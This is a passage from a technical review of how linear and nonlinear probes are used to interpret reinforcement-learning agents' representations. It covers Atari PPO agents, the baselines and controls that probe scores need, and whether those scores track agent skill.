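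The number of active units in a Pong agent depends partly on the brightness of the picture, so a low count doesn't show that the agent keeps only what the game requires. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, which pushes many units permanently to zero. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) subtracted the average screen from every frame, and the number of active units rose from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63. Agents with a trained encoder had 58 to 64 active units in the same layer. Three active units can be enough for expert play, but Norton withdrew the earlier claim that the number of active units measures how complex a game is.

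These agents also show that a low probe score on a random network doesn't mean its features lack information about the ball. In the earlier experiments, all five of Norton's agents with a random encoder finished between +16 and +20 at Pong, on a scale from −21 to +21. They needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero. In Breakout, three such agents scored 221, 303 and 351, against 388 with a trained encoder. The later layers could learn to play from random features, although the probe score for the untrained 2019 network was only 0.10 in Pong. However, Norton's encoder produces 3,136 numbers from four stacked frames, while the 2019 baseline compresses a single frame into 256.

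Anand and colleagues probed the last hidden layer, directly before the action probabilities. An agent could extract the ball's position in an early layer and combine it with other information later, and a probe on the last layer would then miss it. Alain and Bengio found that deeper layers give better linear probes, but they tested image classifiers, which had learned to output the label being probed. For an agent, the height of a ball is at most an intermediate step. Still, the untrained network had to pass its information through the same layer, so the choice of layer can explain the gap only in combination with some effect of training on that layer. Probing each layer of the same agents would show where the score drops.

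The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot use, as in the Breakout layer that Zhang probed. In Pong, however, replacing the linear probe on one of Zhang's world models with a small neural network raised the R² only from 0.97 to 0.995. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares how well decoders recover the input from trained and random image classifiers. In 18 of 20 cases, replacing the linear decoder with a much larger nonlinear one did not change which network allowed better recovery. By analogy, the Atari agents would probably still score below the untrained network in most games if the probes were nonlinear, but photograph classifiers are very different from PPO agents. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines PPO's features with mutual information, which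 measures both linear and nonlinear dependence.

### When a one-pixel error counts as a miss

A reviewer of the paper by Anand and colleagues objected to the 256-way classifier. Positions and clocks are ordered quantities, but the classifier treats their values as 256 unrelated categories. The reviewer argued that it would be very hard to predict the exact byte every time, with no allowance for an error of a few pixels. The reviewer suggested scoring position predictions by distance. For variables that really are categories, the reviewer suggested a classifier with only as many classes as the variable has possible values.

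Suppose the ball's height is 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 in five frames, and we compare two probes:

| True height | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 60 |
| 90 | 88 | 90 |
| 120 | 121 | 180 |
| 150 | 149 | 60 |
| 180 | 182 | 90 |
| Exact hits | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean error | 1.6 | 48 |

Probe A never predicts the ball's exact position, so its accuracy and F1 are zero, but its predictions are always close. Probe B has an accuracy of 40%, and its predictions are far off in the remaining 60% of frames.

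To turn the error into a score, we can compare it with the error of a constant guess. Always guessing the middle height of 120 gives errors of 60, 30, 0, 30 and 60, or 36 on average. The score is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean error of the probe}}{\text{mean error of the constant guess}}$$

which gives 0.96 for A and −0.33 for B. With both coordinates, the error is the straight-line distance between the true and the predicted position. A guess that is 3 pixels off horizontally and 4 vertically misses by 5. On Atari, such a score makes sense only for labels that are true quantities, and not for codes like the stored heights in Kangaroo.

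Anand and colleagues report accuracy alongside F1 for the encoders trained without reward. Accuracy also requires the probe to predict the exact value, so adding it doesn't answer the objection, and the two averages are nearly the same (0.69 and 0.68 for ST-DIM). After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still had doubts about classifying ordered variables without coarser bins or partial credit for near misses, but accepted the measure because the paper applied it consistently.

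The agents and the untrained network face the same strict test, but it could still put the agents at a disadvantage. A random encoder isn't trained to discard fine detail, so some of the exact pixel position may survive in its output. An agent whose paddle is 16 pixels tall can return the ball without encoding the ball's exact height, so training may leave it with only a coarse position, and its results would then look like probe A's. Refitting the probes as regressions on the same activations would test this with little extra compute. If the agents then overtook the untrained network in games like Pong and Breakout, much of the 2019 result would be due to the precision the original probes required.

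### Later evidence

The results for encoders trained without reward have been reproduced. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, repeated the ST-DIM experiment on 20 games with frames from a random player. On the 19 games in both papers, ST-DIM averaged 0.72 in the original and 0.71 in the repeat. When they hid 40% of each frame behind random noise, the mean over their 20 games fell from 0.70 to 0.34, but it was 0.64 if the encoder had been trained on noisy frames too. A low score can therefore result from a mismatch between the frames used for training and for probing. That is unlikely to explain the PPO agents' scores, since those agents produced their own frames. An encoder may not need Atari data, because *Pretrained Encoders are All You Need* found that encoders pretrained on large collections of images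 matched self-supervised ones on these games.

Neither paper probes agents trained on reward. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how strongly such agents attend to objects like the ball or a score display as they learn Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents for each combination of game and algorithm. Early in training, attention developed in broadly similar ways under four common algorithms (PPO, A2C, DQN and QR-DQN). This is weak evidence that the 2019 result isn't specific to PPO, because attention to an object doesn't show whether a linear probe could recover the object's position.

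Outside Atari, probes can score high on reward-trained agents. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), agents solve sliding-tile puzzles made from pictures, and a linear probe predicts the arrangement of the tiles from the encoder. For one agent, which combines reward with learning to predict its own future activations, the probe was right 94% of the time when the puzzles came from a pool of 5 pictures and 75% with a pool of 10. The extra objective may account for some of this accuracy. Also, unlike Pong, a sliding puzzle requires the agent to know where every tile is, so the agent has little to gain from discarding part of the state.

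## What should a probe score be compared with?

The trained agents' mean F1 of 0.27 is hard to interpret without a baseline. It is higher than the 0.11 from a constant guess but lower than the untrained network's 0.38. Each comparison helps prevent a different mistake, so a researcher who runs only one can still misread the score.

### Constant guesses and shuffled labels

If an agent has three lives in 90% of the held-out frames, two in 7% and one in 3%, a probe that always predicts three is right 90% of the time without using the activations. Comparing the probe with a majority baseline avoids crediting the network with this accuracy. The baseline always predicts the most frequent value in the training frames, and it is scored on the held-out frames with the same measure as the probe. The measure has to be the same because this constant guess, despite its 90% accuracy, has an average F1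 of only 0.32 (0.95 for three lives and zero for the other two values).

*When Does Reward Teach State?* turns the comparison into one number, called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s - m}{1 - m}$$

Here $s$ is the probe's held-out accuracy and $m$ is the majority baseline. Recovery is the fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the probe closes. In the example with three lives, an accuracy of 0.92 corresponds to a recovery of only 0.20. R² doesn't need this correction, because always guessing the mean scores 0.

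To test the fitting procedure, the researcher shuffles the labels among the frames, then refits and scores the probe. A classifier should now do no better than the majority baseline. If it does better, the evaluation has a flaw, such as test frames in the training set.

With a regression probe, the shuffled score also shows how easily the probe can fit noise. For ordinary least squares with $p$ activations and $n$ independent training frames, the expected R² on shuffled labels is roughly $-p/(n-p)$, or −0.03 with 256 activations and 8,000 frames. Zhang trained on 8,000 frames in each round and got about −0.5 with shuffled labels on Breakout, so those probes could fit noise far more easily.

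*Understanding the limits of latent world models* trains the control probe to predict shuffled labels from the true simulator state instead of the activations. The same control works for every network in the comparison, but it cannot reveal overfitting to a particular network's activations.

Shuffling labels frame by frame also misses any gain the real probe gets from near-copies in the training set. Neighbouring frames of Pong look almost the same but have unrelated labels after the shuffle, so the control probe can't benefit from their similarity. To detect this gain, the researcher can swap whole label sequences between games, so that the frames of one game carry the labels of another in their original order. If the probe still beats the majority baseline, it is either memorising neighbouring frames or using something that all games share, such as the time step.

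### The raw observation

Some labels can be predicted easily from the pixels alone, and fitting the same kind of probe to the pixels shows which ones. In Breakout, Zhang found that a linear probe on raw pixels predicted the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9989 and the score with 0.9998. The two world models scored barely higher, so their near-perfect results on these labels are not evidence that training produced anything useful. For the ball's horizontal position, however, the pixel probe scored −1.31 and the world models 0.85 and 0.81.

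The gap for the ball is probably smaller than these numbers indicate. A linear probe can in principle locate a bright ball on a fixed background by giving each pixel a weight proportional to its column. A score far below zero means the probe overfitted, which is likely when an image has thousands of pixels and the training set only 8,000 frames. Zhang's baseline with a random model has the same problem. It scored about −1.2 on all four labels, worse than the shuffled labels, even though two of the four are easy to get from the pixels. Such a badly fitted baseline is too easy to beat, so the researcher should choose the penalty $\alpha$ separately for each baseline, using frames not used in the final test.

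Comparing the score with that of a probe on the raw observation matters even more when the label has to be inferred. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes a Sokoban-playing agent for where it will move later and in which direction it will push each box. A probe could learn to predict some of these moves from the board layout, so the paper also fits baseline probes to the observation to see how much of the score comes from the agent rather than the probe.

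### The untrained network

The random-network baseline prevents researchers from mistaking the effect of the architecture for the effect of training. They build the same network with fresh random weights, record its activations on the same frames and fit the same probe to the same layer. One set of random weights may be unusually good or bad, so they need several.

A probe on an untrained network still scores above zero. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the image and keep the results in their places, so a ball in the upper left produces activity in the upper left even when the filters are random. Later layers mix these values, but random mixing rarely cancels a difference between two frames completely.

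A linear probe can recover a lot from random features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) described each input by two hidden numbers, turned these into 256 values with fixed random cosine waves, and fed the values to a small untrained network. With about 100 units in the network, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. For a broad class of random features and smooth quantities, the underlying theorem guarantees that some linear map predicts the quantity as accurately as desired, given enough features. Atari frames are much harder than two hidden numbers, so the untrained encoders of 2019 fell well short of near-perfect recovery.

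Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the probe backwards as well, to predict the activations from the labels:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{h}_i$ is the best linear prediction of the activation vector $h_i$ from the labels and $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation vector. In their simulation with 1,024 units, the ordinary probe scored about 1 on random and trained networks alike. The reverse score was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained one and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. In the random network, the two hidden numbers accounted for only a small part of what varied in the activations. For a Pong agent, a researcher could predict the activations from the six labels in the same way. A low score would be ambiguous, since the activations may follow quantities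 without a label or depend on the labels along a curve.

If a probe scores higher on a trained agent than on a random network, training has made more of the label linearly decodable, but the label may still be useless for the agent's task. Belinkov describes control datasets, in which every training example has the same value of some property, so that the property cannot help with the task. Probes were still able to predict the property from networks trained on such data.

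However, a probe score below the baseline does not show that an agent lacks what it needs. Norton, an independent researcher, trained PPO agents that could win at Pong with frozen random convolutional layers. In one set of training runs, the game repeated the previous action in up to a quarter of the steps instead of taking the new one, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a fixed series of moves. Three agents with frozen convolutional layers reached scores of +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7, and three with trained ones reached +14.4, +20.5 and +20.6.

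Near-expert play at Pong evidently doesn't require convolutional features better than random ones. But three agents are a small sample, and the later layers, which hold 72.5% of the network's parameters, did learn.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn a table of answers instead of detecting something that the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this in research on language. They probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its random label. The difference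 between the two scores is the selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were nearly equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could have memorised nearly all of its answers.

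Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could identify individual words more easily in the first layer, which would explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

Belinkov notes that it's unclear how to apply control tasks to labels that don't belong to individual words. Labels for game frames have this problem. If a researcher replaced each ball height in Pong with its own random number, a softmax probe would score exactly as before, because it only has to tell the heights apart, and selectivity would be zero for every network.

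The random label has to depend on something else that recurs from game to game, because a probe can only apply a memorised answer to something that appeared in its training data. In Sokoban, it could be the square the agent stands on, with one random label per square. In Pong, it could be the combination of the two paddles' heights, rounded to a few steps. Hewitt and Liang point out that the best possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. If the researcher gave each frame its own random label, the control score would always be at chance, and selectivity would provide no information beyond the majority baseline.

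*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks differ too much from the real task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best control model only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a different problem with a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a control score depends on the probe alone, since a network's representations may make some random labels easy to learn.

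*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks and takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. For game-playing agents, that conclusion also requires the random-network baseline. A probe on a random encoder that preserves the picture's layout can score high on the ball's position and low on arbitrary labels, so selectivity can be high even when the encoder has learned nothing.

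### The supervised ceiling

The supervised network's score serves as a ceiling. If a network trained directly on the labels cannot predict one of them, a probe's failure to predict it from the agent's activations isn't informative, because the network may be too small, the object hard to see or the label wrong.

The recovery formula can take the ceiling into account. With $c$ for the supervised network's score,

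$$\text{recovery relative to the ceiling} = \frac{s - m}{c - m}$$

On frames from PPO agents, Anand and colleagues (2019) reported mean scores across games of 0.11 for the majority baseline, 0.27 for the trained agents, 0.38 for an untrained network and 0.78 for a supervised network. The trained agents therefore recovered $(0.27 - 0.11)/(0.78 - 0.11) = 0.24$ of the distance between the majority baseline and the supervised network, and the untrained network recovered $(0.38 - 0.11)/(0.78 - 0.11) = 0.40$. Averaging the per-game ratios gives almost the same results, 0.25 and 0.40.

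*When Does Reward Teach State?* defines recovery for accuracy, so applying the formula to F1 is an adaptation. The result of 0.24 only shows where the agents' score falls between two reference points. It does not mean that the agents encode a quarter of the game state, because an averaged F1 score is not a share of frames.

The ceiling is an estimate and can be too low. In Tennis, the PPO agent outscored the supervised network, so the formula gives a recovery of 1.11, although the maximum should be 1. Too little training data can lower the ceiling in this way. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, 10,000 samples were too few to train the supervised network properly on one 20-state automaton, but with 104,000 its accuracy reached 1.0. The recovery ratio also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the majority baseline, because small errors in either score then change it a lot.

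### Larger probes and the dispute over complexity

A small neural network fitted to the same activations can find information that a linear probe misses, but it needs its own baselines, especially one from the untrained agent. Zhang calls the difference in R² between the two probes a "selectivity gap". It shows how much of the information the linear probe misses, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

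Researchers disagree about which of the two scores should count. Those who prefer simple probes argue that a complex one may construct a feature that the network never uses. According to Belinkov's summary, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues instead for the most powerful probe, because the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain about the label, and that probe gives the best estimate.

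No layer adds information about the input, so an unlimited probe could get most Atari labels from the screen alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does but is much less useful to a reader. If an unlimited probe succeeded on an agent's activations, that would show only that the network had kept the information.

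That can still be worth knowing where a linear probe does no better than a constant guess, as in Montezuma's Revenge. The linear score instead measures roughly what the agents' own last step could use, because the 2019 PPO agents computed their action probabilities from the probed activations with only a linear layer and a softmax.

Changing the probe's settings doesn't resolve the dispute. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably make neural-network probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, but researchers would have to search for such a setting for each task.

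Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how hard the label is to learn from the activations. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next, larger block, and so on until the receiver has all of them. The total number of bits is

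$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible label values, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ labels. For a ball height with 256 possible values, sending 35,000 labels without a model takes 8 bits each, or 280,000 bits. If the probe can learn the height from 1,000 frames, nearly all the later labels are cheap. If it needs 20,000 frames, the total is much larger, even though both probes may end up equally accurate.

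Voita and Titov's neural-network probe, applied to the input layer of ELMo, predicted random labels more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But sending the random labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. This measure, called description length, also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, a trained first layer gave 97.8% accuracy and a code of 192,000 bits, while a random layer gave 95.7% and 294,000 bits.

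For Atari labels, description length would also give credit for near misses. A probe that spreads its probability evenly over the correct ball height and its two neighbours adds only 1.6 bits for that frame. The result still depends on the kind of probe chosen, as Belinkov points out, so description length only partly resolves the dispute. Reporting both a linear and a nonlinear score, each with its own baseline, shows readers how much the choice matters.

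### Splitting the data by episode

Splitting the data by frame instead of by whole game (or episode) puts a near-copy of almost every held-out frame in the training set. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of all frames to the training set, a typical held-out frame has a $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%, chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours there. Labels that change slowly make this worse. In Pong, for example, the score may stay the same for hundreds of frames.

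*When Does Reward Teach State?* avoids leakage by training on 70% of the episodes and testing on the other 30%. Anand and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, and Zhang describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention whether each game stayed in one fold. Any leakage could have raised the scores of both trained and untrained networks, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Splitting the data by episode can still put identical episodes in the training and test sets if the game is deterministic and the agent always picks its highest-ranked action. Random starting positions or occasional random actions prevent this. The certainty of the score also depends on the number of test episodes. Ten thousand frames from ten games of Pong provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent frames would, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole games.

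### Skilled agents see fewer situations

A skilled agent meets only some of a game's situations, so a probe trained on frames from the agent's play can score well by learning the agent's habits. Switching from a random player's frames to a PPO agent's can raise or lower the score even when the encoder has learned nothing. In Anand and colleagues' data, an untrained encoder's score fell from 0.51 to 0.34 in Breakout and rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in Bowling.

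Two agents' probe scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same frames. The researcher can record games by players of different skill and show the same recordings to every agent. Frames from random play are a simple alternative, and *Understanding the limits of latent world models* probes its models on episodes from both random and expert players. An agent with memory has to receive each recorded game from the beginning, because its activations depend on what came before.

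A low score on shared frames may only mean that the network handles unfamiliar images badly, since an expert agent may never have seen the positions a beginner gets into. Reporting both the shared and the on-policy score, each with a majority baseline and an untrained network on the same frames, separates the effect of unfamiliar frames from differences in what the network encodes, and takes little extra work.

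### Time step, score and last action

A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the label, such as the score instead of the number of dots eaten in Ms. Pac-Man. Many quantities in a game rise or fall with time, so a probe could predict them fairly well from a network that encodes the time step, or just the clock on the screen. Labels can also be correlated with the agent's actions. If a Pong agent moves up whenever the ball is above its paddle, a probe for "ball above paddle" may be detecting the chosen action, especially in the layer just before the agent's decision.

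*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on language models to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) exceeds the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

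For an agent, the researcher can shuffle ball heights only among frames from the same time step of different games. The control labels are then still related to the time step, but not to anything else about the frame. The researcher can also shuffle labels within groups of frames that share a score or a last action.

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, can handle several such quantities at once. It fits one probe to the stand-ins $B$ together with the activations $h$, and another to $B$ with zeros in place of the activations:

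$$\text{gain} = \text{score}([B; h]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

Suppose a probe for the number of dots eaten has an R² of 0.95 from the game score alone, 0.90 from the activations alone and 0.97 from both. The conditional gain from adding the activations to the score is 0.02, which is two-fifths of the variance the score left unexplained. Subtracting the score's R² from the activations' R² gives −0.05 and misses this gain. In language models, measuring the conditional gain showed that information about parts of speech beyond the identity of the word lasted into deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

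The agent may still represent the concept even if the gain is small. If the agent moves up because it represents the ball as above the paddle, conditioning on the action removes the information that led to that action. Frames in which the action doesn't depend on this representation are better evidence, such as those in which the game forces a random action on the agent.

### Seeds and checkpoints

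Training the same agent twice with different random seeds can produce different activations. Norton's three frozen Pong agents had 5, 7 and 11 active units in the first trained layer. A claim about a training method therefore needs several independently trained agents, not just more frames from one agent, and its margin of error should reflect the spread between those agents. The probe's own seed also matters when two scores are close. Voita and Titov found that one layer of ELMo beat another by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with a different seed.

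Scores also change during training, so a researcher who probes twenty saved versions of an agent and reports only the best score will overstate the result. *When Does Reward Teach State?* avoids this problem by always probing the last version after a fixed amount of training. Choosing the best layer can also overstate the result, so the researcher should choose it on separate validation frames and do the same for the untrained network.

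### A minimum report

| Comparison | Error it prevents | Minimum to report |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | Crediting the network with a common label value | Baseline on the same frames and measure, or recovery |
| Shuffled labels | Trusting a probe that fits noise or a flawed evaluation | Score after shuffling frames, and after swapping label sequences between games |
| Raw observation | Crediting the network with what the probe can get from the picture | Same kind of probe on the pixels, with its own tuned penalty |
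| Untrained network | Mistaking the effect of the architecture for learning | Mean and spread over several sets of random weights, same layer and frames |
| Control task | Mistaking memorised answers for a represented quantity | Control score, selectivity and the rule behind the random labels |
| Supervised ceiling | Blaming the agent for a limit of the network, frames or labels | Supervised score and amount of training data |
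| Larger nonlinear probe | Taking a nonlinear format for missing information | Linear and nonlinear scores, each with an untrained baseline |
| Split by episode | Rewarding memory of neighbouring frames | Number of training and test episodes |
| Shared or random-play frames | Mistaking a narrow range of situations for better encoding | Scores on on-policy and shared frames, with baselines for both |
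| Time step, score and last action | Mistaking a stand-in for the label | Conditional gain, or a shuffle within groups |
| Several seeds, fixed checkpoint | Generalising from one lucky agent | Number of agents, spread, and rule for choosing checkpoint and layer |

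## Do agents that play better have higher probe scores?

Anand and colleagues' Pong agent won its games 21 to 0 although its average probe F1 was only 0.09, so expert play doesn't require a high probe score. Probe scores could still predict skill across several agents or encoders on the same game. In tests on Atari games, sliding puzzles and small artificial machines, the result depended largely on whether the task required the labelled quantity.

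### Pretrained encoders on Atari

Training a single Atari agent on top of a pretrained encoder can take 8 to 12 hours, and the result varies a lot between random seeds. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a probe that takes minutes and predicts which encoder will lead to the best agent. They trained encoders without reward on recorded play, then froze each one and trained only the layers after it to play. This second stage lasted 100,000 steps, about two hours of human play, and they repeated it ten times in each of nine games. They measured skill with the human-normalised score:

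$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

A random player gets 0 and the human player gets 1. The main probe predicts whether a frame brings a reward. To compare probe scores with skill, Zhang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and measures whether both put the encoders in the same order:

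$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of encoders and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of encoder $i$. The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders. For the nine encoders in the paper's main comparison, the calculation looks like this:

| Encoder | Reward-probe F1 (%) | Human-normalised score | Rank by probe | Rank by score | $d$ |
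|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.7 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 56.2 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 62.2 | 0.35 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 63.4 | 0.37 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| E | 64.9 | 0.34 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 67.4 | 0.50 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| G | 67.7 | 0.83 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| H | 69.0 | 0.58 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| I | 70.3 | 0.96 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/720 = 0.93$. The ranks don't show how much better one agent will be than another. Encoders F and G differ by 0.3 points on the probe, but G's agents score 0.83 and F's score 0.50.

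Zhang and colleagues also tested labels from the console's memory, by running the probes of Anand and colleagues on the four games that both papers cover (Boxing, Seaquest, Frostbite and Demon Attack). The average F1 had a rank correlation of 0.527 with the agents' scores, lower than the 0.782 for the reward probe on the same games. They calculated p-values by shuffling the rankings 50,000 times and counting how often the shuffled rankings had a higher correlation. The p-value for the memory labels was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the p-value for the reward probe was below it.

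These numbers come from very few encoders. The coefficient and p-value for the memory labels are consistent with a sample of ten. With ten encoders, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9 for the coefficient of 0.527. The memory labels could therefore predict skill as well as the reward probe does, or not at all. Four games are also a small sample, and results vary between games. Even the reward probe's correlation was significant in only three of the nine games when each was tested separately.

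The correlation may be weaker because the 2019 average gives the clock and the score display as much weight as the agent's position, although an agent rarely needs to read them to choose its next move. The reward probe predicts whether a frame brings a reward, which is closely related to the expected return that the agent has to estimate. But its score isn't always a good guide either. Zhang and colleagues point out that even an untrained network will do well on this probe if rewarded frames look very different from the rest.

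The result for reward probes also holds on more games. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, compared 11 ways of pretraining an encoder on 26 Atari games. The figures in their main table give a rank correlation between probe performance and agents' scores of 0.95 for the reward probe and 0.89 for a probe that predicts an expert's action. They did not probe for memory labels.

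In both papers, the encoders had finished training before the agent began to learn the game. The correlations therefore show that agents tend to learn more from encoders with higher probe scores, not that learning to play raises a probe score. In the 2019 agents, learning to play apparently lowered the score.

### Sliding puzzles

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* uses probes to predict where every tile is, and also compares their accuracy with how fast the agent learns. Each puzzle is a picture cut into a 3 by 3 grid with one tile missing, and all the pictures in a training run come from the same pool. The researchers count the steps until the agent solves 80% of its puzzles, up to 10 million steps.

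*Sliding Puzzles Gym* reports a Pearson correlation of −0.81 between probe accuracy and the number of training steps an agent needed (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹³), so agents with more accurate probes tended to learn faster. With a pool of 5 pictures, for example, a standard soft actor-critic (SAC) agent had a probe accuracy of 97.6% and needed 0.91 million steps. A version that also learned to reconstruct its input with a variational autoencoder had a probe accuracy of 78.2% and needed 5.30 million steps. More training doesn't explain the higher accuracy, because runs stopped early once an agent solved 100 puzzles in a row.

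The size of the pool explains part of the correlation. More pictures make the tiles harder to recognise and the puzzle harder to learn, so accuracy and steps would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing the paper's 11 types of agent at a single pool size removes this effect. With 5 pictures, the rank correlation between accuracy and steps is about −0.4. With 10 pictures it is about −0.9, or −0.7 with the step counts from another of the paper's tables, which differ for a few agents. With one picture, every agent's probe was at least 99.5% accurate, although the slowest agent needed nearly nine times as many steps as the fastest.

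The training algorithm also matters. With 10 pictures, an SAC agent trained on randomly recoloured images had a probe accuracy of 89.7% and needed 0.82 million steps. A PPO agent with a pretrained encoder had nearly the same accuracy, 89.5%, but needed 9.17 million steps.

A sliding puzzle is an unusually favourable case because every tile matters to the task. After each valid move that doesn't solve the puzzle, the agent's reward is minus the total distance of the tiles from their places, scaled to between −1 and 0. An agent that loses track of one tile can't estimate its return correctly and may choose the wrong move. The puzzle result is therefore good evidence that probe scores follow learning speed when the labels cover what the agent needs. It doesn't carry over to an average of all labels for an Atari game, some of which the agent can ignore.

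### An automaton whose state the agent never sees

For many Atari games, nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to say how far an agent falls short of it. *When Does Reward Teach State?*, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher James Allchin, avoids this problem by using finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a small number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability $c$, here 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, the time remaining and whether it controls the current step, but not the automaton's state. Its reward is 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

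Because the automaton is known, the best possible result can be calculated backwards from the end. Let $V(q, r)$ be the chance of winning from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, if the agent plays perfectly. With no steps left, $V(q, 0)$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. Before that,

$$V(q,r) = c \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\, \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{a} V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$ and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols. The first term covers the steps that the agent controls, and the second covers the random ones.

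In the parity task, the agent wins if the sequence contains an even number of 1s, so the state is either even or odd. On the last step, the agent controls the symbol half the time and can then always win. Otherwise the symbol is random, and the agent wins half the time. This gives $V = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ from either state, and since both states are worth the same, the value is also 0.75 at every earlier step. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin reports every agent's return as a fraction of the optimum.

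In Parity, an agent's return is closely tied to its knowledge of the state. The agent's choices affect whether it wins only if it controls the last step, since a random last symbol makes even and odd equally likely. If it picks the right symbol with probability $g$ when it controls that step, its overall probability of winning is $0.5g + 0.25$. A return of 0.80 corresponds to winning 60% of the time, so $g$ is 0.70.

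The supervised ceiling here is an accuracy of 1.00. Allchin trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the true states, and it reached this accuracy even on sequences four times as long as those in training.

The agents used the same kind of network and trained with either PPO or A2C, a simpler algorithm. The probe gap in this table is the accuracy of a linear probe for the state minus the majority baseline. Besides parity, it includes a task where the agent wins if the symbols form a binary number divisible by three. Each value is a mean over five agents, with the final reward credited equally to all of the agent's actions:

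| Task | Algorithm | Return (random play) | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 (0.67) | +0.01 |
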